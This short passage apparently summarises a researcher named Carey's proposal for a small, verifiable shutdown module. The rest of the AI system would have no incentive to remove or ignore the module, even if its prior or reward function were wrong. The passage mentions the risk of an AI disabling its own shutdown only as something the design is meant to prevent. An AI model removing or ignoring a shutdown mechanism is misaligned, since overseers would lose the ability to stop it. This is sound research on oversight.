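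Carey would prefer a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify. The rest of the system would have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its prior, reward function or list of possible actions were wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system but doesn't provide one.
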